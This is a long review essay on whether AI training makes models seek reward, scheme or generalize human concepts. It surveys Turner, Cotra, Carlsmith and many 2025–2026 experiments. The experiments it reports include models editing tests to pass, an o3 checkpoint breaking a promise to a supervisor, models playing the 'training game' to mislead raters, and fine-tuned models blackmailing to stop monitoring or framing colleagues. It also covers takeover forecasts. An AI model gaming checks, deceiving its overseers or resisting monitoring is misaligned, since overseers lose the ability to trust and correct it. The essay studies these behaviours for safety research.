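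The robot might later learn what the button does, but Turner argues that by then it will already have aims that involve trash. Pressing the button would train it to press the button again instead of clearing up. A robot that could foresee this would leave the button alone, much as people avoid drugs that would change what they care about.

Turner also answers two common arguments for expecting agents to pursue reward. The first relies on theorems showing that some learning algorithms eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. These theorems assume far more exploration than is realistic, since a robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. The second is that training selects agents for getting reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded goal is the only red object around, an agent that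 heads for red objects scores as well as one that wants reward.

The reply about selection is sound, because this is another case of underspecification, but we can't use it to predict which concept a network will learn. The story about the robot does lead to a prediction, which depends on the network not already thinking about reward when training begins. Turner limited the essay to policy-gradient methods, and conceded in 2025 that a language model can have such thoughts early in reinforcement learning because of its pretraining. He now accepts that RLHF may reinforce them and says the question is empirical.

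### Planning agents and capable models

Some critics object that many systems plan for reward. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, searches through possible moves and uses a network to estimate how good each resulting position is. The critics argue that with enough search, the system would correct any errors in those estimates, such as overvaluing captured pieces, and choose whatever led to the real reward. Turner replies that most of AlphaZero's strength comes from the trained estimates, not from searching over the reward itself. The example cannot show whether a system seeks reward, because the reward in a board game is for winning, so an agent that wants to win and one that wants the reward choose the same moves.

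Ajeya Cotra reaches a pessimistic conclusion with a different argument in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Cotra imagines a company that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research on a computer, with people rating its work on many kinds of task. A model able to do machine learning research would know that it was in training and would understand its raters' biases. Raters sometimes hold false beliefs or overlook harms, and Alex would then get more reward by misleading them. Cotra calls this "playing the training game," which means trying to look as good as possible to the raters, whatever they intended.

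Better raters would make fewer mistakes, but as in the example of the mistaken grader, even a few mistakes would favour a model that plays the game. If raters made no mistakes, an honest model would earn just as much reward. Cotra suspects that training would favour playing the game even then, but doesn't defend this view in the essay.

An inductive bias might favour honesty even when honesty earns slightly less reward. Cotra replies that it would be reckless to rely on training to be powerful enough to produce a brilliant scientist yet weak in exactly the way that keeps the model honest. This is good advice for a developer but weaker as a prediction, because training doesn't always find the highest-scoring rule. The models trained on MNLI, for example, kept relying on word overlap although the correct rule would have scored better.

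In the essay's *Appendices*, Cotra describes experiments that would be persuasive evidence against this view. Researchers would have to predict, many times and in different areas, exactly how a model would fail to use an ability that training rewards. For instance, they might predict that a model that can recognize red and is rewarded for approaching red objects would approach purple ones instead. This puts the burden of proof on optimists. By the same standard, anyone who expects models to play the training game should have to predict when the models will start and what they will do.

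Cotra's forecast of a takeover also depends on what Alex would do once thousands of copies of it were doing research that people could no longer follow. The surest way to get a high reward might then be to seize control of how rewards are given, and Cotra thinks most other motives would also lead Alex to seek control. Both arguments assume that whatever strategy Alex learned in the laboratory would carry over to this very different situation.

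### Counting possible goals

Turner has since argued more broadly that many arguments for AI catastrophe rest on unsupported steps of this kind. One of his examples is from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which says that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal. Turner objects that modern methods mostly use reward to control how strongly a network is updated. Critics reply that Bostrom was discussing agents that learn to estimate future reward and act on those estimates, so Turner's point about policy-gradient methods does not refute him.

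Turner mainly criticizes the counting argument for scheming. A model schemes when it behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. According to the argument, training will probably produce a schemer because many goals would give a model a reason to scheme and only a few are the ones developers want.

Turner, drawing on work by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, points out that by the same reasoning, neural networks would never generalize, since most rules that fit the training data fail on new cases. But networks often do generalize, because training does not pick at random from the rules that fit.

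Evan Hubinger agreed that counting rules this way is invalid, but said his own arguments had counted something else, such as the settings of a network's weights that would produce each kind of model. If a million settings produce one rule and only ten produce another, training may find the first much more easily. Turner replied that nobody understands networks well enough to do this count. That seems right, and until somebody can, the counting argument is weak.

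But refuting an argument for scheming does not show that scheming is unlikely. Turner says the probability "plummets" without the counting argument, and several critics asked what justified such a low starting estimate. One alignment researcher who accepted much of the criticism still put the chance at about 5% for a model made by scaling up pretraining and adding a little RLHF. Turner's claim also excluded models that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. He agreed that long reinforcement learning on autonomous tasks could be dangerous, and developers now do a great deal of it.

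### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Ordinary behaviour is poor evidence about whether a model seeks reward, because pleasing the grader and doing what the developers intend usually look the same. Even reward hacking, which means scoring well by cheating, is not conclusive evidence. In an example from OpenAI, a boat in a racing game circled to collect bonus points and never finished the race. Training had rewarded circling directly, so the boat may have learned only to circle.

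Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards cause its behaviour. To measure it, they change those beliefs. They fine-tune one copy of a model on invented articles and memos which say that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. In one case, the choice is between building a list with a one-line expression, called a comprehension, and building it with a loop. A second copy gets documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then write programs, and the researchers calculate

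gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions),

where R is the share of programs that use comprehensions. The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with users.

The comparison needs two parties with opposite preferences. When the researchers tried documents about only one party's preferences, models inferred that the others probably wanted the same thing, so a model trying to please users might also have followed the grader. The documents never describe how an AI responds to the preferences, because that would give the model behaviour to copy. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a capable model might recognize a test if it saw them there.

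To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The test correctly identified the grader and leadership versions in all four sets of coding tasks. It identified the user version in only one set, and in the other three that version slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think the user version had learned its role less well than the others.

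They then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as the run went on. Their preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed much less, so the models had not just become more responsive to all documents. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

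A similar test of honesty required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool it needed to complete its task. When the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion and OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty, a late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% when the preferences were swapped. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A model may behave well because it knows it is being trained, so good behaviour in training is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

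The method can also distinguish reward-seeking from a narrow habit of cheating. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks where they could earn reward by editing the tests that checked their work. If a model had learned only to edit tests, a grader's preference for comprehensions should not affect its code, and the documents never mentioned editing tests. Yet the average gap in favour of the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose from 2 points to 15. Learning to cheat seems to have made both models more responsive to graders in general, though Kimi showed no clear increase on one of the other sets of tasks.

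These results come from short coding tasks and, for the trend over time, from a single training run. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents repeatedly before the method worked, so if a new model showed no gap, it would be hard to tell whether it was indifferent to graders or had not absorbed the documents. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, a newer model, which reports that suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader during training changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. This is evidence that the model was using that representation, and it indicates that a language model, unlike the robot in Turner's story, can be thinking about its grader while it earns reward.

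### What a model learns before it cheats

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) followed this kind of learning through a training run. They rewarded a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, for passing incomplete tests, which it could pass in three ways without solving the problem. One way was to return an object that compares as equal to anything. At each checkpoint they showed the model finished programs and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and how it could pass without being correct.

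The model began to do well on these questions at about steps 27, 47 and 103 of training respectively, but it did not cheat often until about step 164. In its explanations at step 40, it called 82% of a fixed set of cheating programs correct solutions. By step 200, it called only 14% of them correct and 74% wrong.

The answers helped predict later cheating. Some checkpoints cheated less than 5% of the time but did well on all three questions, and 20 steps later they cheated 37% of the time. Checkpoints that already cheated 15% to 30% of the time but did poorly on the questions reached only 25%.

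When Beigi and colleagues switched to a reward for actually solving the problem, cheating fell from 40% to 3%, but the model's understanding of how to fool the tests barely changed. When they restored the old reward, cheating became common again within 22 steps. The result shows that a correct reward can suppress a behaviour without removing what the model learned from an incorrect one, although a model that had already learned to cheat would probably relearn it quickly in any case.

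Removing the associated patterns from the model's internal activity lowered cheating by 26 percentage points and hardly affected its coding ability on problems without a grader. The removal also led to more ordinary failures and fewer partly correct programs, so the patterns do more than support cheating. Beigi and colleagues describe what the model learned as a capability, which it could use to satisfy both the tests and the user. They have strong evidence that what the model learned can be read from its internal activity and fairly strong evidence that it affects the model's behavior, but they do not show that the model wants reward.

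### When cheating spreads

In late 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models which learned to cheat on the company's own coding tasks also misbehaved elsewhere. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) says these models cooperated with malicious actors, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to undermine oversight, much as models trained to write insecure code can turn malicious in unrelated conversations. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three measures that worked against this misbehavior: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable.

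Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated Anthropic's experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Their models consistently learned to cheat, but wider misbehaviour appeared only in some models and some runs. Contrary to Anthropic's result, the models misbehaved most on average when a prompt had asked them to cheat, though one of the researchers agreed that the differences were too uncertain to mean much.

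Jose and Stastny got a clearer result with Llama 3.3 70B. They rewarded it for passing the tests on 103 coding problems, but the tests were wrong, so it could pass only by cheating. They also gave it hints about how to cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more willing to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, or to frame a colleague for breaking the law. In other runs, they added to the prompt that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Those models cheated too, but misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that had never learned to cheat.

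The reward and the cheating were the same in both sets of runs, but the models learned different things about how to behave elsewhere. A likely explanation is that models learn to associate cheating with bad character during pretraining. Training on cheating that goes against what the developers want would then strengthen a general tendency to misbehave, whereas cheating that the prompt permits would be a way of following instructions.

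Experiments without reinforcement learning fit this explanation. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model on programs that passed one visible test by returning a fixed answer. When the training prompts asked for programs that would work only on that test, the model later cheated less and wrote more correct programs under ordinary prompts. Unrelated instructions worked much worse. In a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), another team told a model during training that it was a malicious assistant, which almost eliminated the wider misbehaviour that three harmful datasets otherwise caused.

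The method is sensitive to details. In an experiment on models that agree with users' mistakes, Wichers and colleagues found that changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" in the prompt made it much less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that it also fails when the prompt cannot get the model to produce the unwanted behaviour, for example when a safety-trained model refuses to write hate speech. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can leave misbehaviour hidden until something in the context triggers it.

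Jose and Stastny also tried to give the same permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents saying that reward hacking helps developers find flaws in their tests. The model came to endorse this view and defended it when challenged, but after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than a model not trained on the documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create new associations more easily than override old ones. This is also a reason for caution about Højmark and colleagues' method, which relies on similar documents to change what a model believes.

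Developers can also teach cheating by accident. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) found that a model could learn to cheat when only 1% of its fine-tuning examples involved cheating. Reinforcement learning then made the cheating more common and spread it to other kinds of task.

### Which versions of the claim have support

There is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model's choices depend more on what it expects a grader to reward. When Højmark and colleagues changed that expectation, the choices changed, including choices about honesty. So far this evidence covers a few models, mostly on coding tasks. No evidence supports the stronger claim that training with reward must make a model seek reward, and the CoinRun agents are evidence against it.

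It is less clear whether any of these models would pass Turner's test of preferring the reward to the task. One o3 checkpoint, asked for an odd number, noticed that the grader rewarded even ones and disregarded the request. Beigi and colleagues' model submitted programs that it had described as wrong. But Højmark and colleagues picked the first example by hand, and a habit of doing whatever passes the grader would explain both examples. A model might also try to satisfy its grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. The belief test cannot distinguish this from wanting reward for its own sake.

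Anthropic's study and Jose and Stastny's work support the claim that rewarding a model for cheating can make it misbehave more widely, but the effect varies between models and depends on how the prompt describes the cheating. The claim that reward will lead a model to seize power has much less support. Blackmail in a fictional office is some evidence that a model might resist oversight, but none of these experiments tested whether a model would try to take lasting control of its own rewards, which is what Cotra's forecast requires.

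## If a model already understands human concepts, can training make it act on them?

A chatbot is trained on a vast amount of text about promises, lies and confessions before anyone fine-tunes it to be honest. Fine-tuning may therefore only have to select a concept the model already has. That sounds much easier than building one, as a network trained from scratch to read X-rays must do for pneumonia. This is the best general defence of training claims because it offers what Hubinger calls a nudge, a reason to expect training to select the intended concept rather than a rival.

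### The case for pretrained concepts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made this argument in a November 2025 essay responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book predicts that training will leave AI systems with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high reward, and that these will lead to catastrophe once the systems are powerful. It relies heavily on Soares's comparison between training and natural selection.

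Carlsmith replies that natural selection could not have made early humans want to maximize their genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. A language model acquires concepts such as honesty and harmlessness very early in its development, so those concepts are more likely to shape its motives.

Carlsmith also points out that fairly basic methods like RLHF have produced assistants that behave decently, even on inputs somewhat unlike their training data. People who worry about AI often cite incidents like the Microsoft Bing chatbot's bad behaviour in 2023 as evidence that alignment is hard. Carlsmith complains that they don't treat the rarity of such incidents, or good behaviour in new situations, as evidence that alignment is easy.

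Good behaviour is evidence that alignment is easy, but it can be weaker evidence than bad behaviour is that alignment is hard. Suppose an observer thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and gives a model a 95% chance of passing a certain test if alignment is hard and a 99% chance if alignment is easy. A pass lowers the observer's probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 49%, while a failure raises it to 83%. It would take about 39 independent passes to offset one failure. Pessimists who expect even badly motivated models to behave well most of the time can therefore give more weight to failures than to passes, but they can't ignore a long run of passes.

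Carlsmith accepts that a model can know what a concept means without being moved by it. Soares expects this to happen. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he predicts that trained minds will come to value odd, specific things that happened to correlate with the training signal. His example is food. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate what helped them survive and reproduce, but people ended up with preferences as specific as liking ice cream only when it is frozen.

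The example doesn't answer Carlsmith's point, since the human mind had no concept of nutrition for natural selection to work with either. But the experiments with the Charter show that Soares's broader worry is reasonable. A model that already has the intended concept seems more likely to learn to act on it than on rival concepts, but a small amount of contrary evidence can reverse that advantage.

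### Insecure code and praise for dictators

Some of the best evidence that fine-tuning can select a broad existing concept comes from an accidental discovery. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code, an effect now called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

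Training on secure code did not have this effect, and training on the same insecure code mostly did not either when the conversation presented it as material for a security course. The flawed code alone therefore does not explain the change, which apparently depended on what the code implied about whoever had written it.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and that later training refines the one it plays as the assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is.

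Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 that the assistant is well-meaning rather than malicious, and that a malicious assistant is ten times as likely as a well-meaning one to hide a flaw in a program. Three flawed programs then make the odds even. If the user has asked for flawed code to show a class, either kind of assistant would supply it, so the odds stay at 1,000 to 1. The same reasoning would explain a stranger result that Marks and colleagues mention, in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 19th century.

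Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that the effect isn't limited to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme to a user who needed money quickly.

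Fine-tuning might have this effect by weakening a model's earlier safety training. To check, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. This version already behaved badly in some ways but was not broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning on the wrong answers made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version had become, so the loss of safety training cannot be the whole explanation.

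The researchers also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. A reward carries far less information than a full example answer, so they suggest that training drew on something already present in the model. Some of the models referred in their written reasoning to a different character, such as a "bad boy persona".

### Looking for the villain inside

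To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity as the model processed pretraining text, then looked for features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. The feature with the strongest control over misalignment, which they called the "toxic persona", normally responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better. Several other influential features responded to sarcasm.

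*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open models. Increasing the activity of a single feature made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

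These features come from comparing a model before and after harmful training, so they don't show whether the relevant structure was fully formed beforehand. Nadaf looked for it in Qwen2.5-14B before any such training. The model processed identical answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the same speaker as cautious, so differences in its internal activity could reflect only the change in the speaker's description. The patterns of difference for four unrelated subjects overlapped heavily. Removing the shared pattern throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the shared pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

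This is strong evidence of causal use, but removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad habit, so the model may have stayed aligned because it learned little from the training. Nadaf studied a model that had already been through instruction training, so the pattern may not have come from pretraining.

It is still puzzling that models don't learn the narrower lesson, since a model that gave terrible financial advice and was otherwise decent would fit the training data too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such a model by varying how the size of the weight updates changed during training. None of their runs fitted the bad advice equally well while behaving meaningfully better elsewhere. They cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that the broad solution is easier to reach than the narrow one by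 measures of efficiency and stability, which means the inductive bias here favours the broad concept.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model adopts a generally evil character. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how different each test prompt was from the harmful training data. The more different the prompt, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 experiments, measured at the layer of each network where the relationship was strongest. Models that had only been told to act evil showed no consistent relationship.

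The form of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the internal pattern associated with its own misalignment lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the pattern from a model trained on insecure code instead raised the rate to 15.3%. If both models had learned the same villainous persona, removing either pattern should have lowered the rate.

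These results are evidence against the theory that a single evil persona takes over everywhere. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which a model has many unpleasant characters available and is more likely to play one in situations that resemble its training. Wang and colleagues themselves found that models trained on bad code more often talked about control and invading privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. As of November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still called it an open question why the effects of narrow training spread so widely.

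The effect can also be fragile. In Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs, models gave misaligned answers more often after training on the educational version (4.5% to 8.0%) than on the insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%), the reverse of what Betley and colleagues had found. Wang and colleagues reported that about 120 examples of secure code almost completely realigned a misaligned GPT-4o. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similarly quick recovery in other models depended largely on the length of the training answers.

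Emergent misalignment is evidence both for and against relying on pretrained concepts. It supports the idea that a small dataset can bring out a broad concept the model already has, but the developer does not get to choose which concept. Someone who claimed that "we train on bad car advice, so the model learns to give bad car advice" would have been right about training fit but badly wrong about transfer. The dataset does not have to be entirely bad, either. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, although with code it took 75%.

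### When good behaviour spreads

If narrow bad examples can bring out a bad character, narrow good examples might bring out a good one. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Mistral 7B, a small model that had learned to be helpful but had no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned each version of the model on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 good responses to one kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. The resulting models did much better on a broad safety test. They also improved on kinds of request that the researchers had filtered out of the training data, such as those for help with weapons.

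A model that had learned to refuse anything that sounds bad would also pass this test, so passing it does not show that the models cared about preventing harm. To learn more, Del Pinal and colleagues wrote the training answers according to four ethical outlooks, including one that judges acts by their consequences and one based on duties. Even models trained on a single kind of request came to agree with statements typical of the outlook used in their training. The interviews about the Charter showed that agreement with a statement is weak evidence about motives, but here it at least helps distinguish between outlooks that all recommend refusing.

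Some outlooks also carried over to new situations better than others, and the one that did best on familiar requests did not always do best on unfamiliar ones. Del Pinal and colleagues borrow Goodman's idea that some concepts are more "projectable" than others. They suggest that developers should prefer an ethical outlook that is well represented in pretraining, because a model can extend it more reliably.

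### What models read about AI

A chatbot's idea of how an AI behaves may come from pretraining. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model supplied the goal of making paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock example from writing about AI takeover, and it is hard to see how Claude's later training could have rewarded that goal.

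*Alignment Pretraining* tested the influence of such writing directly. Its researchers trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens and varied only what the text said about AI. They then described situations in which an AI could, for instance, deceive its developers, and asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The researchers had written thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations for some of these questions, but none for the others.

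| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents made up about 1% of the training text. The low rate on questions without matching documents suggests the last model had not just memorized answers. The benefit also persisted after later training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. When a prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, that model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

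The model trained on more text about misaligned AIs was worse at first, but after both models received the same later training, it chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. If so, developers can't predict how a model will act just from whether its early training text portrayed AIs favourably.

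Choosing between two written options is also an easy test, since a model could pass by learning that AIs in stories pick the responsible option. OpenAI found no consistent benefit from the same documents in realistic chats and agent tasks. The researchers trained only one model per condition because of the cost. They also found that reading about well-behaved AIs did not protect a model against emergent misalignment. Pretraining can make a good character easier to elicit, but training on a narrow set of bad examples may still elicit a different one.

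The cheese experiment also had mixed results. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied the influence of pretraining in an artificial setting where the researchers controlled all of it. For a difficult task, the spread of misbehaviour to new domains seemed to depend on whether pretraining had included that behaviour.

### How exact does the concept have to be?

Training might produce a concept close but not identical to honesty, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty". It matches honesty throughout training and testing but differs in some unusual cases. Carlsmith's second argument is that this mismatch need not be disastrous, depending on what the system uses the concept for.

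Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a system that pursues some long-term outcome as hard as it can. If its values are slightly wrong, the world it creates may contain almost nothing that people care about. Carlsmith largely grants this but thinks developers should instead build a system that follows instructions and refuses to seize power or resist shutdown. Such a system would treat honesty as a limit on its actions rather than something to maximize. It could still pursue a long-term goal within those limits when told to.

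Carlsmith compares the two uses to recognizing cats and creating the most cat-like image possible. A classifier with an odd concept of a cat can still label most new photographs correctly, but an image that maximizes that concept might not look like a cat at all. Likewise, two people may disagree about whether some far-fetched statement counts as a lie, but we can still trust both of them not to commit fraud. The system's refusals only have to hold in the dangerous situations it meets.

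The main objection is that a system looking for ways to achieve a goal will also find the gaps in its own rules. Suppose its concept of honesty wrongly permits 1% of dishonest plans for taking power. If ten such plans would work, and the errors are independent, there is about a 10% chance that it permits at least one of them. If 300 would work, the chance is about 95%. A capable system considers many plans, so a concept of honesty that looks reliable on single cases may still permit a dishonest plan that works.

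Carlsmith calls this problem the "nearest unblocked neighbor" and considers it one of the two biggest for this approach. His response is partly to limit the system's options, which in the example means keeping the number of workable plans close to ten. Other defenders reply that a rule need not be a fixed list of forbidden acts, because a system could use its full intelligence to judge whether a new plan violates the rule's spirit. Critics answer that nobody knows how to keep that judgement reliable as a system becomes more capable.

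The other big problem is how much weight to give the refusals. The system will lie when enough is at stake if the weight is too low, but may become too cautious to be useful if it is too high. Its understanding of the world might also change in a way that alters what it counts as lying. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that intelligent minds generally tend to resist this sort of obedience.

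The comparison with image recognition may also be too reassuring. Redwood's filter only had to recognize injuries in stories, and people could still fool it. Carlsmith agrees that a system able to destroy the world must meet a far higher standard than an image classifier. He also concedes that tolerance for imperfect concepts does not protect against a model that behaves well only to mislead its developers. His earlier essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* treats preventing such deception as a separate step, to be completed before anyone relies on good behaviour carrying over from safe situations to dangerous ones.

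Soares argues that this last step cannot be tested properly in advance. A town could appoint Bob as its mock dictator and watch how he behaves, but Bob would know that the townspeople could still remove him, so his conduct would reveal little about what he would do with a real army. Carlsmith replies that the difference between the test and the real situation need not be so large. Developers could make a system more capable only while it has no dangerous options, then train and test it at that level before giving it more freedom. He also points out that nobody has made a rigorous case that a slightly wrong rule for refusing would usually fail catastrophically. He proposes training models on one set of options and testing them on others to measure how well refusals carry over. Such experiments could show how quickly refusals become unreliable as the options grow less familiar, though researchers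 would still have to extrapolate to a system that could really take power.

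## What evidence should a claim about what training teaches have to show?

Carlsmith's proposed experiments on refusals would test a single claim about what training teaches. A general standard should apply to any such claim, whether people offer it as a reason for hope or alarm. The eight requirements below are a synthesis, but most come from research teams that a weaker check had misled or nearly misled.

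1. State which sense of "learned" the claim uses.
2. Name the strongest rival concepts.
3. Predict the results on separating cases before running them.
4. Compare the result with control training, using several seeds.
5. Change the training recipe and see whether the result holds.
6. Test the model on new kinds of task.
7. Change the network's internal activity and check that its behaviour changes as predicted.
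8. Allow for a model that recognizes tests.

### Before the training run

A plan should state the sense in which training "teaches" something, because that determines how much evidence the plan needs. This requirement is a synthesis that replaces Hubinger's training goal. If the claim is only that the model fits its training data, testing it on fresh questions of the same kind is enough. A claim that the learning transfers has to meet the first six requirements. A claim that information can be read from the model needs a probe that passes its own separating cases, and a claim that the model uses that information also needs an intervention. A claim about the model's goals has to meet all eight requirements, because a model with the wrong goal may have a reason to pass tests.

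Naming rivals is also a synthesis of Hubinger's training rationale and the practice, in research on eliciting latent knowledge, of looking for the learner that would defeat a plan. The strongest rival is one that a network could easily learn and that would be harmful if learned. Candidates often come from whatever produced the labels, such as a grader's opinion, or from features that never vary in the training data.

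In the first version of their crew-assignment experiment, Baines and colleagues could not fully separate following the Charter from saving money. When the Charter left several candidate crews, models chose the cheapest. The researchers noticed the problem only when they tested a trained model. In the final version, the Charter always determines a single crew. The researchers also adjusted the prices until a model trained on neither motive chose roughly evenly between them, which made a preference in either direction easier to see.

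Hopkins and colleagues now recommend registering simple tests in advance. A useful prediction would go further and also state the result implied by each rival account of what the model learned. If their fine-tuned lie detectors had learned the intended concept, they should have performed nearly as well on new types of lie as on familiar ones. Performance should have dropped sharply if the detectors had learned to recognize the surface form of each setting instead. Hopkins and colleagues found a large drop and then offered three explanations for it. All three are plausible, but they were easier to produce after the result was known than a prediction would have been beforehand.

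A prediction must also be about the concept itself, not something that usually accompanies it. When Baines and colleagues trained models on more documents about Python 4, a programming language they had invented, the models solved more problems, including some whose reference solutions used rules missing from the fine-tuning examples. The models solved these with workarounds that avoided those rules, so their success wasn't evidence that they were applying the rules.

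### Controls and changes of recipe

OpenAI's study of midtraining shows why a claim about what training teaches needs a control model. On the study's chat tests, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did at least as well as a model that had skipped this stage, and much better on two of the tests. That comparison alone would suggest that the good behavior described in the documents made the difference. But a third model, trained on documents about badly behaved AIs, did about as well as the first on most of the tests. A good control model therefore gets the same amount of training on data that leaves out the intended concept or reverses it.

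Controls can also rule out more ordinary explanations. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of their comparisons after cutting every dataset to exactly 8,000 transcripts and got similar results, so dataset size did not explain the differences they had found. Hopkins and colleagues at first counted an answer as sycophantic if it moved towards the user's opinion. They found that this measure needed a control, because mentioning an opinion sometimes changed the model's answer at random, in either direction. If, for example, 10% of answers moved towards the user's view and 6% moved away, random variation could account for more than half of the apparent sycophancy.

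D'Amour and colleagues' work on underspecification shows why several seeds are needed. If half of training runs learn the intended concept, a researcher who trains one model has an even chance of reporting a success, and another team that repeats the training once has an even chance of failing. Even five successes in five runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 45%.

Baines and colleagues provide the main evidence on what happens when the training recipe changes. A few conflicting examples reversed the effect of midtraining, and changing the algorithm greatly weakened it. Midtraining on documents about the Charter raised a Gemma 4 model's rate of Charter choices by 34 percentage points when followed by fine-tuning on example answers, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A developer who has tested only one algorithm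 should not assume that the result holds for another.

In the main tests, the Charter's crew cost on average about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew. The researchers also ran tests with this ratio fixed at different values. As the price rose, a model fine-tuned only on ambiguous examples kept following the Charter at about the same rate. After training with 2% conflicting examples, its rate of following the Charter fell sharply as the price rose. Varying the price measures how firmly a model holds to a rule, which a single success rate cannot do.

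A test on a new kind of task works only if developers keep that kind of task out of training. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios like their blackmail test, they made that test less informative and improved the model's behavior little elsewhere. The inductive bias probe also tests transfer, but in small networks. A harder check for large models is whether an improvement persists under adversarial pressure, and Jagadeesh and colleagues reported gains that did.

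### Evidence from inside the network

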